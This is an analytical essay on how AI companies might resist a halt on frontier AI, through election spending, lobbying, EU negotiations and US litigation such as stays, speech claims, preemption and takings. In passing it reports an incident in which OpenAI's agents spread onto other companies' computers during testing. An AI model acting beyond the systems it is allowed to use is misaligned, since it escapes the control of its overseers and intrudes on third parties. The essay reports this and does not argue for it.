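The super PAC network Leading the Future, launched in August 2025, wants light regulation and one national law that overrides state laws. Stan's *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (2026) reports that the venture capitalists Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz gave it $25 million each, and that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife Anna are also among its largest donors. According to Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026), the network said by April that it and its affiliates had raised more than $140 million.

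Public First wants stronger AI safeguards and was set up to counter Leading the Future. Its nonprofit arm, Public First Action, said in June that it had raised $80 million (Axios, *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million*, 2026). Anthropic has given the nonprofit $40 million in all. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reports that Anthropic barred the nonprofit from spending this money on elections, but Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, personally gave $1 million to Public First's super PACs.

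AI-focused super PACs spent $72.3 million on the congressional elections, according to *The AI Factions* (Gage, 2026). Groups that wanted stronger rules spent $44.4 million of that, and groups that wanted light rules spent $27.9 million. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs a group that campaigns for AI safeguards, told POGO that "all of the money is on the side of no regulation", but that was not true of these elections. Much of the money on both sides came from the industry. Molly White, a researcher who tracks the spending, said in a report carried by the radio station WYSU (2026) that the contest "really mirrors the corporate competition between OpenAI and Anthropic".

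The networks fought hardest over the June Democratic primary in New York's 12th district, in Manhattan. Alex Bores, one of the candidates, had co-written the RAISE Act, New York's law on the safety of advanced models. Leading the Future spent about $8 million against him. Groups that wanted stronger rules spent between $15 million and $19 million supporting him, depending on which groups are counted. Bores came second to Micah Lasher, who won with 39% of the vote.

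The side that spent about twice as much lost, but that does not show that Leading the Future's $8 million decided the race. *Anthropic and OpenAI waged a $27 million proxy war* (Rogelberg, 2026) reports that Lasher was already expected to win and that the former mayor Michael Bloomberg had supported him with $10 million. Lasher also promised to pursue the same AI rules as Bores. On election night he told the two companies that he would not take his cues from either of them.

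Leading the Future's spending may have been meant to influence other politicians. Adam Kovacevich, a former Google policy executive who runs a technology trade group, told Rogelberg that such spending is partly a signal that anyone who leads a push for regulation without the industry's input will become a target. If the signal works, legislators will decide not to introduce some bills, and election results can't measure that effect.

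### The November elections

Leading the Future backed Republicans in three competitive races in November, and all three lost. The most expensive race was for a Senate seat in South Carolina, where the network supported Darline Graham. Gage gives figures of $3.2 million and $4.8 million for that support. Annie Andrews, the Democrat who beat Graham, called her "Data Center Darline". Alliance for a Better Future, a conservative group that supports the industry, also backed losing Senate candidates in Maine, Michigan and Iowa (White, 2026, *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways*).

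Democrats gained more than 40 House seats and Republicans of every kind lost, so none of this proves that voters were punishing AI money. Public First's results are more informative because it supported both parties for the same reason. The Democrats it backed won, including Scott Wiener, who wrote the California bill that Newsom vetoed in 2024, but most of the Republicans it backed lost. If AI money had decided these races, the two groups should have done about equally well.

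Two smaller groups that campaign against the AI industry's money in politics, Guardrails Alliance and Tomorrow Together, opposed ten candidates between them, and all ten lost. Gage warns against reading much into this, because most of the candidates were Republicans.

Win rates can be just as misleading when they favour the industry. The AI networks copied Fairshake, a super PAC funded by the cryptocurrency industry. Fairshake told an industry newsletter that it had backed the winner in 86 of 93 races. *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) separates those races by how close they were expected to be. Fairshake won all 74 in which its candidate was the favourite, but only 10 of 18 competitive ones, and about half of its $154.5 million went to losing causes.

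The AI networks also preferred safe seats. By late October only 5% of their direct spending had gone to contested general-election races, by Sledge's count. A donation to someone who is certain to win cannot change who sits in Congress, but it may make the winner more willing to listen to the donor. Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026) argues that a super PAC's support can determine whether a new member backs a bill that its donors oppose. Nobody can check that for these candidates until the new Congress votes on AI, but Sam Altman said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

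Voters also decided some questions about AI directly. Of 41 local measures on data centres in ten states, the industry lost all but one, in Harwood, North Dakota. *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (Hashim, 2026) quotes a Goldman Sachs warning from the day after the election that temporary halts on construction could affect about 45% of the planned growth in American data-centre capacity.

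The tally doesn't directly test the effect of money, because it leaves out what each side spent. It does fit Olson's argument about group size, but with residents in the role usually held by companies. People who live near a planned data centre may expect higher electricity bills and pressure on their water supply, so each has enough at stake to collect signatures or turn up to vote. A halt on training more capable models has no such group behind it, because its benefits would be spread across the whole population. A company that loses a local vote can also build somewhere else.

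### What research on lobbying has found

One election year is a small sample, and 2026 was unusual. Political scientists and economists have studied money's influence on hundreds of issues over much longer periods.

The broadest study of lobbying itself is *Lobbying and Policy Change* (2009), by Frank Baumgartner, Jeffrey Berry and colleagues. Earlier researchers had tended to study famous disputes, which are not typical. Baumgartner and colleagues instead picked lobbyists at random from disclosure reports and asked what they had been working on. They followed the resulting 98 issues from 1999 to 2002 through more than 300 interviews. On about 60% of the issues, policy did not change at all. The side that spent more on lobbying won only about half the time, as did the side that gave more to campaigns. The side with more allies among senior officials won nearly four times in five.

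They argue that this happens because rich groups often face other rich groups or have poor ones as allies. They also point out that existing policy reflects earlier contests, which the wealthy may have won. A group that likes current law only has to block changes, which is easy in Congress. No US statute allows officials to stop frontier AI development, so American companies that oppose such a power are defending the status quo and could win for years even if their lobbying had little effect.

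Some government inertia has nothing to do with companies. Lau and colleagues report that after the November elections, some incoming Democratic committee leaders in the House opposed a special panel on AI because it would take authority from their own committees.

Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page (2014) reached a conclusion much closer to the capture view in *Testing Theories of American Politics*. They collected 1,779 survey questions from 1981 to 2002 that asked Americans whether they favoured a particular change in national policy. For each question, they estimated the views of middle-income people and of people at the 90th income percentile. They also recorded the positions of 43 powerful interest groups and checked whether the government made the change within four years. Once they accounted for the views of affluent people and interest groups, the views of middle-income people made almost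 no difference. The government adopted about 45% of the changes that four-fifths of affluent people favoured, and 18% of those that only one-fifth favoured.

Critics have reanalysed the same data. Alexander Branham, Stuart Soroka and Christopher Wlezien (2017) found that majorities of middle-income and affluent people agreed on about 90% of the proposals. In the 185 cases where they disagreed, the affluent got their way only 53% of the time. Omar Bashir (2015) ran simulations that suggested the original method tends to underestimate the influence of ordinary citizens.

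These criticisms weaken the claim that the middle class has no influence, but they don't settle how much influence interest groups have. An income at the 90th percentile was about $146,000 in 2012 dollars, so the affluent people in the study were largely professionals and managers rather than the people who run AI companies, and many of them might support a halt.

The economist Karam Kang (2016) tried to measure what lobbying money buys. She gathered all the energy legislation in the 2007–08 Congress, along with the energy industry's lobbying on it, and built a model in which companies choose how much to spend for or against each proposal based on what they stand to gain and what others spend. She needed the model because companies spend most on the proposals that are hardest to decide, which makes a direct comparison of spending and outcomes misleading. Kang found that lobbying had a very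 small effect on whether a proposal became law, but that the average return on the money was over 130%.

Both results can be true because so much money is at stake. Suppose a proposal is worth $1 billion to a company, and spending $1 million on lobbying raises its chance of passing by 0.23 percentage points. That increase is too small for anyone watching the vote to notice, but it is worth $2.3 million to the company, a return of 130%.

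A halt would put even more money at stake. If it would destroy half of Anthropic's $965 billion valuation, reducing the chance of a halt by one hundredth of a percentage point would be worth about $48 million to shareholders. That is more than six times what OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia together spent on lobbying in the third quarter, so AI companies would have reason to lobby heavily even if it rarely worked. Energy bills are also an imperfect guide, because most of them would fail without any company lobbying against them and none threatened to close the industry.

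### Quiet politics

Averages like these may hide issues on which business nearly always wins. In *Quiet Politics and Business Power* (2011), the political scientist Pepper Culpepper suggests looking for them among issues that get little public attention. He studied how France, Germany, the Netherlands and Japan regulate hostile takeovers, in which a buyer acquires a company against its managers' wishes. Thousands of people can lose their jobs in a takeover, but few voters follow debates about the rules. Culpepper found that organised managers generally got the rules they wanted, whichever party was in power.

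Culpepper attributes managers' influence over takeover law to their lobbying skill and to politicians' deference to their expertise, and gives little credit to campaign donations. A minister who knows little about takeover law, and whose voters don't care about it, has good reason to let the experts draft it. Once voters care about an issue, expertise counts for less, because politicians can win votes by defying business. Culpepper compares takeover law with executive pay, which angered newspapers and voters. Politicians were much more willing to confront managers over pay.

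His argument may explain why Baumgartner and colleagues found that allies in government mattered more than money. It also means that super PAC spending could backfire, because advertisements about AI make more voters pay attention to it.

### Foundation models in the EU's AI Act

In 2023 a few companies nearly got the AI Act's binding rules for the most capable models removed, and campaign money played almost no part. France, whose government did the most to support them, bans corporate donations to parties and candidates.

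In June 2023 the European Parliament voted to impose duties on developers of foundation models, the general-purpose models on which other companies build products. The final text then depended on closed negotiations between the Parliament, the Commission and national governments. The companies already had good access. Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that monitors lobbying in Brussels, counted 97 meetings on AI that senior Commission officials held in 2023. Industry attended 84 and civil-society groups 12.

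In November, France, Germany and Italy opposed binding rules for foundation models and proposed codes of conduct instead, with no penalties at first. France and Germany each had a developer to protect, Mistral and Aleph Alpha. Mistral's adviser Cédric O, a former minister, was also an unusually well-connected advocate for the company. The Parliament's negotiators walked out of one meeting in protest.

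The two sides reached a compromise on 8 December. All developers of general-purpose models would have to document them and respect copyright law. Developers whose models took more than 10<sup>25</sup> operations to train would also have to test them for serious risks, secure them and report serious incidents. Few models had passed that threshold at the time, and open models below it received exemptions. The companies won lighter treatment for smaller developers but lost on the main question, which was whether the duties would be binding. The Commission can now enforce these rules with fines and withdrawals.

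The case is good evidence that access can change a government's position within months, though it is less clear that access was the reason. President Emmanuel Macron said that Europe should not regulate technologies it would then fail to produce, and he may have believed this without Mistral's influence. Mistral's founding in April 2023 gave France a national champion and a persuasive lobbyist at once, so the timing fits dependence as well as capture. Either way, the French government looks credulous, because in February 2024, after months of argument about Europe's technological independence, Mistral announced a partnership with Microsoft, which also invested €15 million. Several members of the Parliament complained that they had been misled.

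### Has AI become too prominent for quiet politics?

Few voters followed the negotiations of 2023, but American politicians have talked about AI far more since then. Tech Oversight's *The AI Election* (2026) found only two advertisements by Democrats and their allies that mentioned Big Tech between 2020 and 2024. For 2026, it found that they had used the theme in 136 federal and state governors' races. Tech Oversight campaigns against the large technology companies and counted broadly, including any advertisement that linked an opponent to Elon Musk's donations. Even so, the increase is too large for broad counting to explain.

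Polls give a more mixed picture. In June, Rogelberg reported on a survey of more than 6,000 people in which AI had risen in importance faster than any other issue but still ranked 29th out of 39. In November, 56% of voters told an NBC exit poll that AI and data centres were a crucial or major factor in their choice. The poll asked about the two together, so the 56% would include people worried only about their electricity bills. *US Midterms Favor Candidates Backing AI Regulation* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) also points out that more people called other issues crucial or major factors, including corruption and the cost of living. Hashim concluded that AI had not decided people's votes outside some local contests.

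The quiet conditions that Culpepper describes clearly no longer hold for data centres, but they still partly hold for frontier training. Voters can see a data centre from the road, whereas a limit on training computation is as technical as a takeover rule, and politicians may still leave it to experts, many of whom work for the companies.

The dispute over state AI laws shows that the industry can do better when a decision doesn't need a public vote. In 2025, large technology companies supported a proposal in Congress to stop states enforcing their own AI laws for up to ten years. It drew wide opposition from governors, parents' groups and politicians in both parties, and in July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it from a budget bill. In December, President Trump pursued much the same aim through an executive order, which needed no vote. An executive order cannot repeal a state law, so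 the companies got less than they had asked Congress for.

A law to halt AI would go through both kinds of politics. Congress would pass it in public, and then officials would have to decide how to measure training, which research to exempt and what evidence would end the halt. US agencies usually invite written comments on such rules. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) analysed 2,664 substantial comments on 40 federal requests about AI to test whether companies use them to overwhelm officials with technical evidence. It found that, in comments of the same length, businesses cited less evidence than others did, while universities, government bodies and civil-society groups cited more research and law.

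That is reassuring about the evidence officials receive, but not about how they use it. Tran and colleagues cite earlier research in which well-resourced commenters, especially businesses, had disproportionate influence on final rules. They also cite a study of 854 federal rules, which found that about two-thirds of agencies' references to comments came with no change to the binding text. Written comments are also the most public part of the process, and Cédric O could influence officials without submitting one.

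## Can a company defeat a halt in court?

A company that cannot block a halt in the legislature can ask a court to overturn it. Federal judges in the United States hold office for life, so campaign money influences them much less than it influences legislators. The company instead needs a recognised legal defence, and several of these do not depend on whether its product is safe.

### Orders that no statute authorises

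An American agency has only the powers Congress gives it. In 1996 the FDA claimed power over cigarettes, arguing that nicotine is a drug, and tobacco companies sued. The Supreme Court ruled 5–4 for the companies in *FDA v. Brown & Williamson* (2000). The majority accepted that smoking was perhaps the country's greatest threat to public health, but that danger helped the companies' case. The FDA has to keep unsafe drugs and devices off the market, so if its powers covered cigarettes it would have to ban them, and Congress had passed six laws since 1965 that assumed they would stay on sale. In 2009 Congress let the FDA regulate tobacco but forbade it to ban cigarettes altogether.

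In *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), the Supreme Court turned similar reasoning into a general rule, known as the major questions doctrine. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) had relied on a little-used part of the Clean Air Act to move electricity generation from coal to gas, wind and solar. The Court held, six to three, that an agency claiming a power of great economic and political significance must point to clear authorisation from Congress.

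Until 2024, courts also had to accept an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous statute. The Supreme Court ended that practice in *Loper Bright v. Raimondo*, and judges now decide for themselves what a statute means. According to an article on the legal news site Mondaq, they still defer to agencies on questions of fact. Agencies also still win cases. Beveridge & Diamond's *D.C. Circuit Upholds EPA Rule Designating PFOA and PFOS* describes one from August 2026, in which seven industry groups challenged EPA's decision to list two long-lasting industrial chemicals as hazardous. The statute let EPA list a substance that "may present substantial danger". The judges read it independently and agreed with the agency.

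An agency that tried to halt frontier AI under an old law on unfair trade practices would probably lose, because stopping an industry large enough to affect national growth is a major question. The bills now before Congress would remove this defence by granting the power expressly. Under the July version of the FRONTIER Act, for example, a developer could dispute whether a risk was "imminent", but could hardly deny that Congress meant to let the Secretary of Commerce suspend a model.

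The outcome is harder to predict with export controls, which the Trump administration used against Anthropic's Fable and Mythos models in June. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 covers sending technology abroad and sharing it with foreigners inside the United States, so a developer could argue that it does not cover selling a model to Americans. But the Act exempts most decisions made under it from the ordinary law on judicial review, so the developer would have to show that officials had plainly exceeded the statute or violated the Constitution.

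Even a security power has limits if officials use it to punish a critic. In August 2026 a federal judge in California found no credible threat behind the Defense Department's decision to label Anthropic a supply-chain risk, according to Law360's *Anthropic Judge Rejects Trump's Nat'l Security 'Blank Check'*. The judge concluded that the department was retaliating for the company's public criticism of the administration.

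### The asbestos ban and the burden of proof

An agency with clear authority must still justify how it uses that authority. EPA began work on asbestos in 1979, reviewed more than a hundred studies, and in 1989 banned almost all asbestos products in three stages. Manufacturers sued in the Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi, which overturned most of the ban in *Corrosion Proof Fittings v. EPA* (1991). The case remains the best guide to how a company can defeat a halt on a product widely agreed to be dangerous.

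The judges objected to how EPA had chosen its remedy, though they did not doubt that asbestos causes cancer. The Toxic Substances Control Act then required the agency to use the "least burdensome" means of protecting people adequately. In the court's view, EPA had to start with mild measures such as warning labels, work out the costs and benefits of each, and move to a harsher one only if the milder ones were inadequate. A total ban, which the manufacturers called the "death penalty alternative", was the harshest measure available and so needed the most evidence. EPA had compared only two situations, a complete ban and no new rules. The five kinds of ban it looked at differed only in their dates.

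The court also thought that parts of the ban cost far too much for the lives they would save. It used EPA's own estimates, which covered 13 years.

| Product | Lives saved | Cost ($m) | Cost per life saved ($m) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pipe | 3 | 128–227 | 43–76 |
| Shingles | 0.32 | 23–34 | 72–106 |
| Coatings | 3.33 | 46–181 | 14–54 |
| Paper products | 0.60 | 4–5 | 7–8 |

These were the ban's weakest parts. EPA expected the whole rule to save 148 lives, or 202 if lives saved later counted as much as lives saved now, at a cost of $450–800 million. That is roughly $2–5 million a life, less than for any product in the table. Brakes and similar products accounted for nearly three-quarters of the benefit, and banning them was relatively cheap. The court said it would have been tempted to uphold that part if cost had been the only dispute. But EPA had not studied whether putting asbestos-free replacement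 brakes in cars designed for asbestos ones would cause more road deaths, even though an engineering study it had commissioned raised doubts about their safety.

EPA had made a similar mistake with pipes. The most likely substitute was PVC, which is made from a chemical known to cause cancer, and EPA had not compared the two risks. It had also hurt its own case by counting only the lives saved before 2000, which raised the estimated cost per life saved. A 20-year-old who started work with asbestos in 1991 could fall ill decades later. EPA called lives saved after 2000 an "unquantified" benefit, but the judges refused to let it justify almost any cost with benefits it had not tried to count.

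EPA had to ask the court whether any of the ban survived, and learned that it still covered only new uses and products that had already left the market. According to Rothschild (2024), the agency never again used the old law to ban a chemical already on sale after 1991. EPA's defeat therefore protected many companies that had not taken part in the case.

### Where the asbestos rule stands now

Congress rewrote the law in 2016. It removed the words "least burdensome", told EPA to ignore cost when deciding whether a chemical posed an unreasonable risk, and required the agency to regulate any chemical that did. In March 2024 EPA used the new law to ban the remaining uses of chrysotile, the only type of asbestos that American companies still imported. EPA gave some users years to phase it out.

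Chemical companies sued in the same court. The Trump administration said in 2025 that it would review the ban, then decided three weeks later to keep it (E&E News, *EPA upholds Biden-era asbestos ban*). At the hearing in June 2026, the government's lawyer argued that if EPA could not ban asbestos, it was unclear when the agency could ban any chemical (Asbestos Disease Awareness Organization, *ADAO Returns to the Fifth Circuit to Defend the Science*, 2026).

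In *Texas Chemistry Council v. EPA* (2026), decided on 19 November, the Fifth Circuit did not rule on whether the asbestos ban was lawful. It dismissed every challenge because nobody had proved standing, a concrete injury that a court can remedy. A company that a rule directly regulates can normally prove this easily, but the manufacturer Olin had withdrawn its case in May. Only trade associations remained, and they had not shown which companies were their members when they sued. The industry could have avoided the dismissal by documenting that membership. Gelman (2026) points out in *No Standing, Asbestos Ban Stands* that this is the first asbestos ban under the Toxic Substances Control Act to survive a challenge on appeal. The decision came 47 years after EPA began work on a ban.

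People who wanted a stronger ban lost in the same way. Firefighters cited data showing that they develop mesothelioma, a cancer caused by asbestos, at twice the normal rate, but the court called their claim of increased risk conjecture. Someone who sued to demand a halt because they feared an AI disaster would face the same obstacle, whereas a developer could challenge a halt as soon as it received the order. Access to the courts therefore favours the side that Olson expected to be better organised anyway.

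A September 2026 ruling suggests that the asbestos ban might not have survived a decision on its merits. Jones (2026) reports in *Methylene Chloride Ruling Limits EPA Rule* that the Fifth Circuit struck down an EPA rule banning 40 of the 53 uses of methylene chloride, an industrial solvent. The judges held that EPA must show an unreasonable risk for each use and could regulate only "to the extent necessary" to remove that risk. They also found no substantial evidence for EPA's assumption that workers wore no protective equipment.

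EPA had plenty of evidence that the solvent was harmful. The first Trump administration had found an unreasonable risk to health in 47 of its 53 uses (Bergeson, *Appellate Court Grants Industry Petitioners’ Petition for Review*, 2026). By the time of the hearing in 2025, however, the agency had chosen not to defend some of the policies behind the rule (Bloomberg Law, *Judges Mull Impact of EPA’s Worker Safety Issue in Solvent Rule*, 2025). An administration close to an industry can thus weaken its predecessor's halt without repealing it, by defending it half-heartedly in court.

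### What an AI regulator would have to prove

Chemical law would be a poor template for regulating AI. A general-purpose model has far more than 53 uses, and the dangers that most worry officials come from what it can do, however customers use it. If Congress copied the Toxic Substances Control Act, a developer could demand proof that each use was dangerous and that monitoring or limits on access would not be enough. It could also argue that customers would switch to a model from a less careful foreign developer, as the asbestos companies pointed to the risks of PVC. Officials would have trouble estimating how many lives they would save by preventing a catastrophe that has never happened.

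Congress can set a test that is easier for an agency to meet. For most agency decisions, a court asks only whether officials considered the relevant facts and explained their choice rationally. In a 1983 case about nuclear waste, the Supreme Court held that judges should be especially deferential when an agency makes predictions at the frontiers of science. Congress can also use wording such as "may present substantial danger", which lets officials act before they are certain.

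Pre-market approval helps regulators even more, because under a licensing system like the one in the MONITOR Act, missing evidence would count against the developer. In 2025 the Supreme Court unanimously sided with the FDA against makers of flavoured vaping liquids, who argued that the agency had changed its demands before refusing to approve their products. Because the companies were asking for permission, the FDA did not have to prove that their liquids were harmful.

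### Is an AI model speech?

The First Amendment to the US Constitution protects freedom of speech, and courts are particularly reluctant to let officials stop speech before anyone publishes it. If a model counted as speech, a government would need an unusually good reason to keep it off the market.

Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student at Berkeley, won the first important rulings on whether software is speech. The government treated his encryption program as a munition and required him to get a licence before publishing its source code. A judge ruled in 1996 that source code was speech. A panel of the federal appeals court for the western states agreed in 1999 and held the licensing system unlawful. The court withdrew that decision to rehear the case with more judges, but the government then relaxed its rules and the rehearing never took place.

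Another appeals court set a limit in 2001. It accepted that a program for breaking the copy protection on DVDs was speech, but upheld an order against posting it online because the order targeted what the program did, not any idea it expressed. This reasoning fits model weights well, because nobody can read billions of numbers the way programmers read source code to learn from each other. Scientists who wanted to publish a better training method would have a stronger claim, which could be a problem for the research restrictions in Scher and colleagues' draft treaty.

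The words a model produces look more like speech, but judges have not settled whether they are. Megan Garcia sued Character Technologies after her 14-year-old son, who had become attached to one of its chatbots, killed himself. In May 2025 Anne Conway, a federal judge in Florida, rejected the company's request to dismiss the case on free-speech grounds, writing that she was not prepared to treat the chatbot's output as speech at that stage. She did let the company rely on its users' right to receive speech. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, so no appeals court reviewed her decision.

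Elon Musk's xAI is testing in several states whether a company can defeat a halt in court. In May 2026 Minnesota's legislators voted 197 to 1 to ban "nudification", the use of AI to make fake sexual images of real people. By one estimate, xAI's Grok had produced about three million sexualised images in 11 days, including 23,000 that appeared to show children. xAI argued that the ban targeted the content of images and was so broad that it might cover pictures of shirtless men. TechSpot reported that the company also said a business whose users made 100,000 such images could owe $50 billion. Judge Donovan Frank refused to block the law, but mainly because xAI had not shown that it would suffer irreparable harm.

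Technology companies have had little success with free-speech claims elsewhere this year. In March a judge refused to suspend a California law that makes developers publish summaries of their training data, and criticised xAI's reliance on "generalizations and hypotheticals" (Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Fails to Block California AI Training-Transparency Law* (2026)). xAI has appealed. In August another judge declined to block California's limits on personalised social media feeds because Google, Meta and TikTok had not shown that the limits violated their rights (Law360's *Google, Meta, Tiktok Still Subject To Calif. Feed Algorithm Law*). Most of these rulings came early in a case, when a company must show that it will probably win, so they may not last.

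The reason for a halt would matter more than whether AI models in general count as speech. When a law singles out speech for its content, the government must usually show that the law is narrowly designed to serve a compelling purpose. A ban on models that express particular political opinions would almost certainly fail that test. The government faces an easier test if the law targets something else and burdens speech only incidentally. In 1986 the Supreme Court let New York officials close a bookshop because of prostitution on the premises. A halt on models that can break into computers would similarly target something other than speech, and a limit on training computation would apply equally to models that write poetry and models that write code.

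Licensing is more vulnerable than either, because making developers get permission before releasing a model resembles the system Bernstein challenged. The government would probably need precise criteria, quick decisions and a prompt route to court to defend licensing.

### The federal campaign against state AI laws

Federal law overrides conflicting state law, but only if Congress has passed a statute, an agency has made a rule under one, or the country has ratified a treaty. Trump's executive order of December 2025 therefore relied on lawsuits. It told the attorney general to create a task force to challenge state AI laws and the Commerce Department to identify the most onerous ones. The Justice Department set up the task force in a memo of 9 January, *Artificial Intelligence Litigation Task Force* (2026). JD Supra's *Inside the DOJ’s New AI Litigation Task Force* explains that its creation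 alone changed no company's obligations, because a state law stays in force until a court blocks it.

Colorado's was the only state law the order named, according to Axios' *Justice Department joins xAI challenge to Colorado AI law* (2026). It required companies to guard against AI systems that discriminate, for example in hiring. xAI sued in April 2026, and the Justice Department joined the case on 24 April. Jenner & Block's *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act* lists xAI's claims, including that the law was vague and interfered with commerce between states. The Justice Department argued more narrowly that Colorado was violating the constitutional guarantee of equal protection by pushing developers to take account of race and sex. That argument would not work against a halt on dangerous models, because a halt would not treat people differently by race or sex.

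Congress, unlike the president, could block states from halting AI development. A bipartisan draft bill that two House members released in June would stop states for three years from making or enforcing laws aimed at the development of AI models, according to Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard*. If it passed, a company could defeat a state's halt on training in court almost automatically.

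### Can one state stop a national product?

Even where Congress has passed no law, the Constitution limits what states can do to interstate trade. Companies often claim that a state law breaks these limits when it forces them to change how they do business nationwide. The Supreme Court made this much harder to argue in *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023). California had banned the sale of pork from the offspring of sows kept in very small pens. Nearly all the pork that Californians eat comes from other states, so most of the cost fell on farmers elsewhere. The Court upheld the law because it treated Californian and outside producers alike, and because a law isn't invalid merely for affecting business in other states.

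States still cannot regulate deals made entirely outside their borders. In 2025 the appeals court for Minnesota and six other states upheld an order pausing a Minnesota law on generic drug prices, because the law applied to transactions "wholly outside of Minnesota" (Bloomberg Law's *Appeals Court Upholds Pause on Minnesota Generic Drug Law* (2025)).

Suppose California wanted to stop the training of models above a certain size. It could forbid such training within the state, but it could not stop developers from using data centres in Texas. It could copy its pork law and ban the sale in California of any model trained above the limit, wherever the training took place. Developers would then have to choose between exceeding the limit and selling the model in the country's most populous state. The law would be a serious deterrent if it survived a court challenge, though a developer could still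 train a large model for its own use or sell it in the other 49 states.

### Compensation for lost property

The US Constitution requires the government to pay for private property it takes for public use. After a halt, a developer would still own its chips, buildings and models but might have no profitable use for some of them. Economists call an investment that loses most of its value this way a *stranded asset*.

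American courts seldom order compensation for such losses. In *Mugler v. Kansas* (1887), the Supreme Court gave nothing to a brewer whose buildings had lost most of their value when Kansas banned alcohol, because the state had only stopped a use it considered harmful. Modern courts weigh the size of the loss, the owner's reasonable expectations and the nature of the government's action. They are more generous to landowners. When the Court ruled in 1992 that a state must normally pay if it makes land worthless, it added that owners of other kinds of property should expect new rules to make their property worthless occasionally.

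AI developers would find it especially hard to argue that a halt upset their expectations. Anthropic has called for a way to pause frontier development, and OpenAI has said that the world might need to slow it. A company that has warned investors and governments about a possible halt can hardly claim that it was unforeseeable.

The government would be more likely to owe money if it seized chips or took a model's weights for its own use. In 2015 the Supreme Court ruled that the government had to pay raisin growers for the part of their crop that a federal programme made them hand over. Scher and colleagues' proposal to make owners keep their chips in monitored facilities falls somewhere between seizure and ordinary regulation.

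Germany shows how a government can end up owing companies money by changing its mind. In late 2010 it extended the working lives of its nuclear reactors by an average of 12 years, then reversed that decision in 2011 after the Fukushima disaster. The country's constitutional court ruled in 2016 that the closures were lawful, but that utilities deserved compensation for some of the electricity they could no longer generate and for money they had spent counting on the extension. In 2021 the government agreed to pay four utilities about €2.4 billion, but the reactors still closed.

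Foreign investors can sometimes avoid national courts and claim under an investment treaty. Philip Morris tried this when Australia required plain packaging for cigarettes. The company moved its Australian business under a Hong Kong subsidiary so that it could use Australia's treaty with Hong Kong, and in 2015 the arbitrators dismissed the claim as an abuse of process. In 2016 it also lost a claim against Uruguay over a rule that health warnings must cover 80% of each packet, and had to pay $7 million towards Uruguay's costs. But the Australian claim still delayed plain packaging in New Zealand, which had announced in 2013 that it would wait for the result before introducing the policy.

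The arbitrators in the Uruguay case noted that the government had never promised Philip Morris that its rules would stay the same. Governments competing for data centres may make such a promise. If they put it in writing, a later halt could be expensive for them, although a claim for compensation cannot stop the halt.

### Does Europe's research exemption cover internal testing?

Developers can also argue that an otherwise valid order does not apply to what they were doing. In Europe, they could claim that an incident like OpenAI's in July falls within the AI Act's exemption for research and testing before a model goes on sale.

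The Act's exemption does not cover testing in real-world conditions, and OpenAI's agents ended up on other companies' computers. A developer could answer that it had planned a test in a closed environment, and that the Act's definition of real-world testing describes something a company does deliberately. Its case would be weaker if it was already selling the model, since the exemption applies only before then, though it might claim that the version under test was new.

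The Commission's best reply comes from the rules for the most capable models. A provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will pass the threshold of 10<sup>25</sup> operations, and it may learn this before training ends. It must also assess serious risks from the model's development, as well as its sale and use. These duties would make little sense if the Act applied to models only once they went on sale. The EU's courts have not decided the question, and the wording offers some support for both sides.

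American legislators could avoid the same dispute by naming internal use in the statute, as the July version of the FRONTIER Act did.

### How a losing case can win time

A lawsuit does not normally suspend the order it challenges. The company has to ask for a *stay*, which pauses an order while the case continues, or for an injunction against enforcing a law. Judges consider how likely the company is to win, whether it would suffer irreparable harm without a pause, how a pause would affect other people, and what is in the public interest.

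Suppose a model earns $2 billion a month and a court challenge to an order withdrawing it will take 18 months. If the developer gets a stay, it earns $36 billion before the court rules, and it keeps that money even if it loses. A company would willingly spend $50 million on lawyers for a small chance of a stay, even if it thought its case was weak.

A stay saved the coal industry money and gave it time. In February 2016 the Supreme Court suspended a power-station rule before any court had ruled on whether it was lawful. Donald Trump won the presidency that November, and his administration repealed the rule in 2019. The rule never took effect, and the Court rejected it in *West Virginia v. EPA* six years after the stay.

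In Colorado, xAI got a pause in enforcement of the state's AI bias law before it had filed its request for an injunction. The company, the Justice Department and the state's attorney general jointly asked the court to suspend the deadlines in the case. On 27 April 2026 a judge ordered the state not to penalise violations until at least 14 days after a ruling on xAI's request (Bloomberg Government's *Colorado AI Bias Law Paused as Musk’s xAI Seeks Injunction* (2026)). The law was due to take effect on 30 June. The law firm Baker McKenzie noted that the pause did not settle whether the law was constitutional. Colorado's legislators meanwhile advanced a narrower version that relied more on disclosure, according to Wharton's *Developments in Accountable AI*.

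Minnesota resisted more strongly, but a company that can afford to keep going to court can lose several times and still get a law paused. xAI sued on 27 July, nearly three months after the state's nudification ban became law and five days before it took effect. Judge Frank refused to block the ban on 31 July and again on 4 September. He wrote that the company would have acted faster if it had "genuinely feared irreparable harm", according to the Minnesota Attorney General's Office's *Judge again denies X.AI’s attempt to block Minnesota’s AI nudification ban* (2026). Miller (2026), in *xAI loses bid to freeze Minnesota AI ‘nudify’ law during appeal*, reports that the judge refused a third time on 9 September, when xAI asked for a pause during its appeal. An appeals court then put the law on hold (CBS News' *Federal appeals court pauses Minnesota's AI "nudification" ban*).

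Suspending a halt on AI while a court hears the case could defeat the halt, because the technology moves so quickly. Training a model takes months, so a six-month stay might let a developer finish the model that officials wanted to prevent. The developer could also publish the weights, after which the government would achieve little by winning the case. The government could use these facts to argue against a stay, or ask the judge to allow one only if the developer kept the model private.

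The emergency orders in the July version of the FRONTIER Act would expire after 45 or 90 days, before most courts could reach a final decision, so the ruling on a stay would in practice decide the case. A company that failed to get a stay would have to comply for the full term even if the order was unlawful, and a company that got one might never have to comply.

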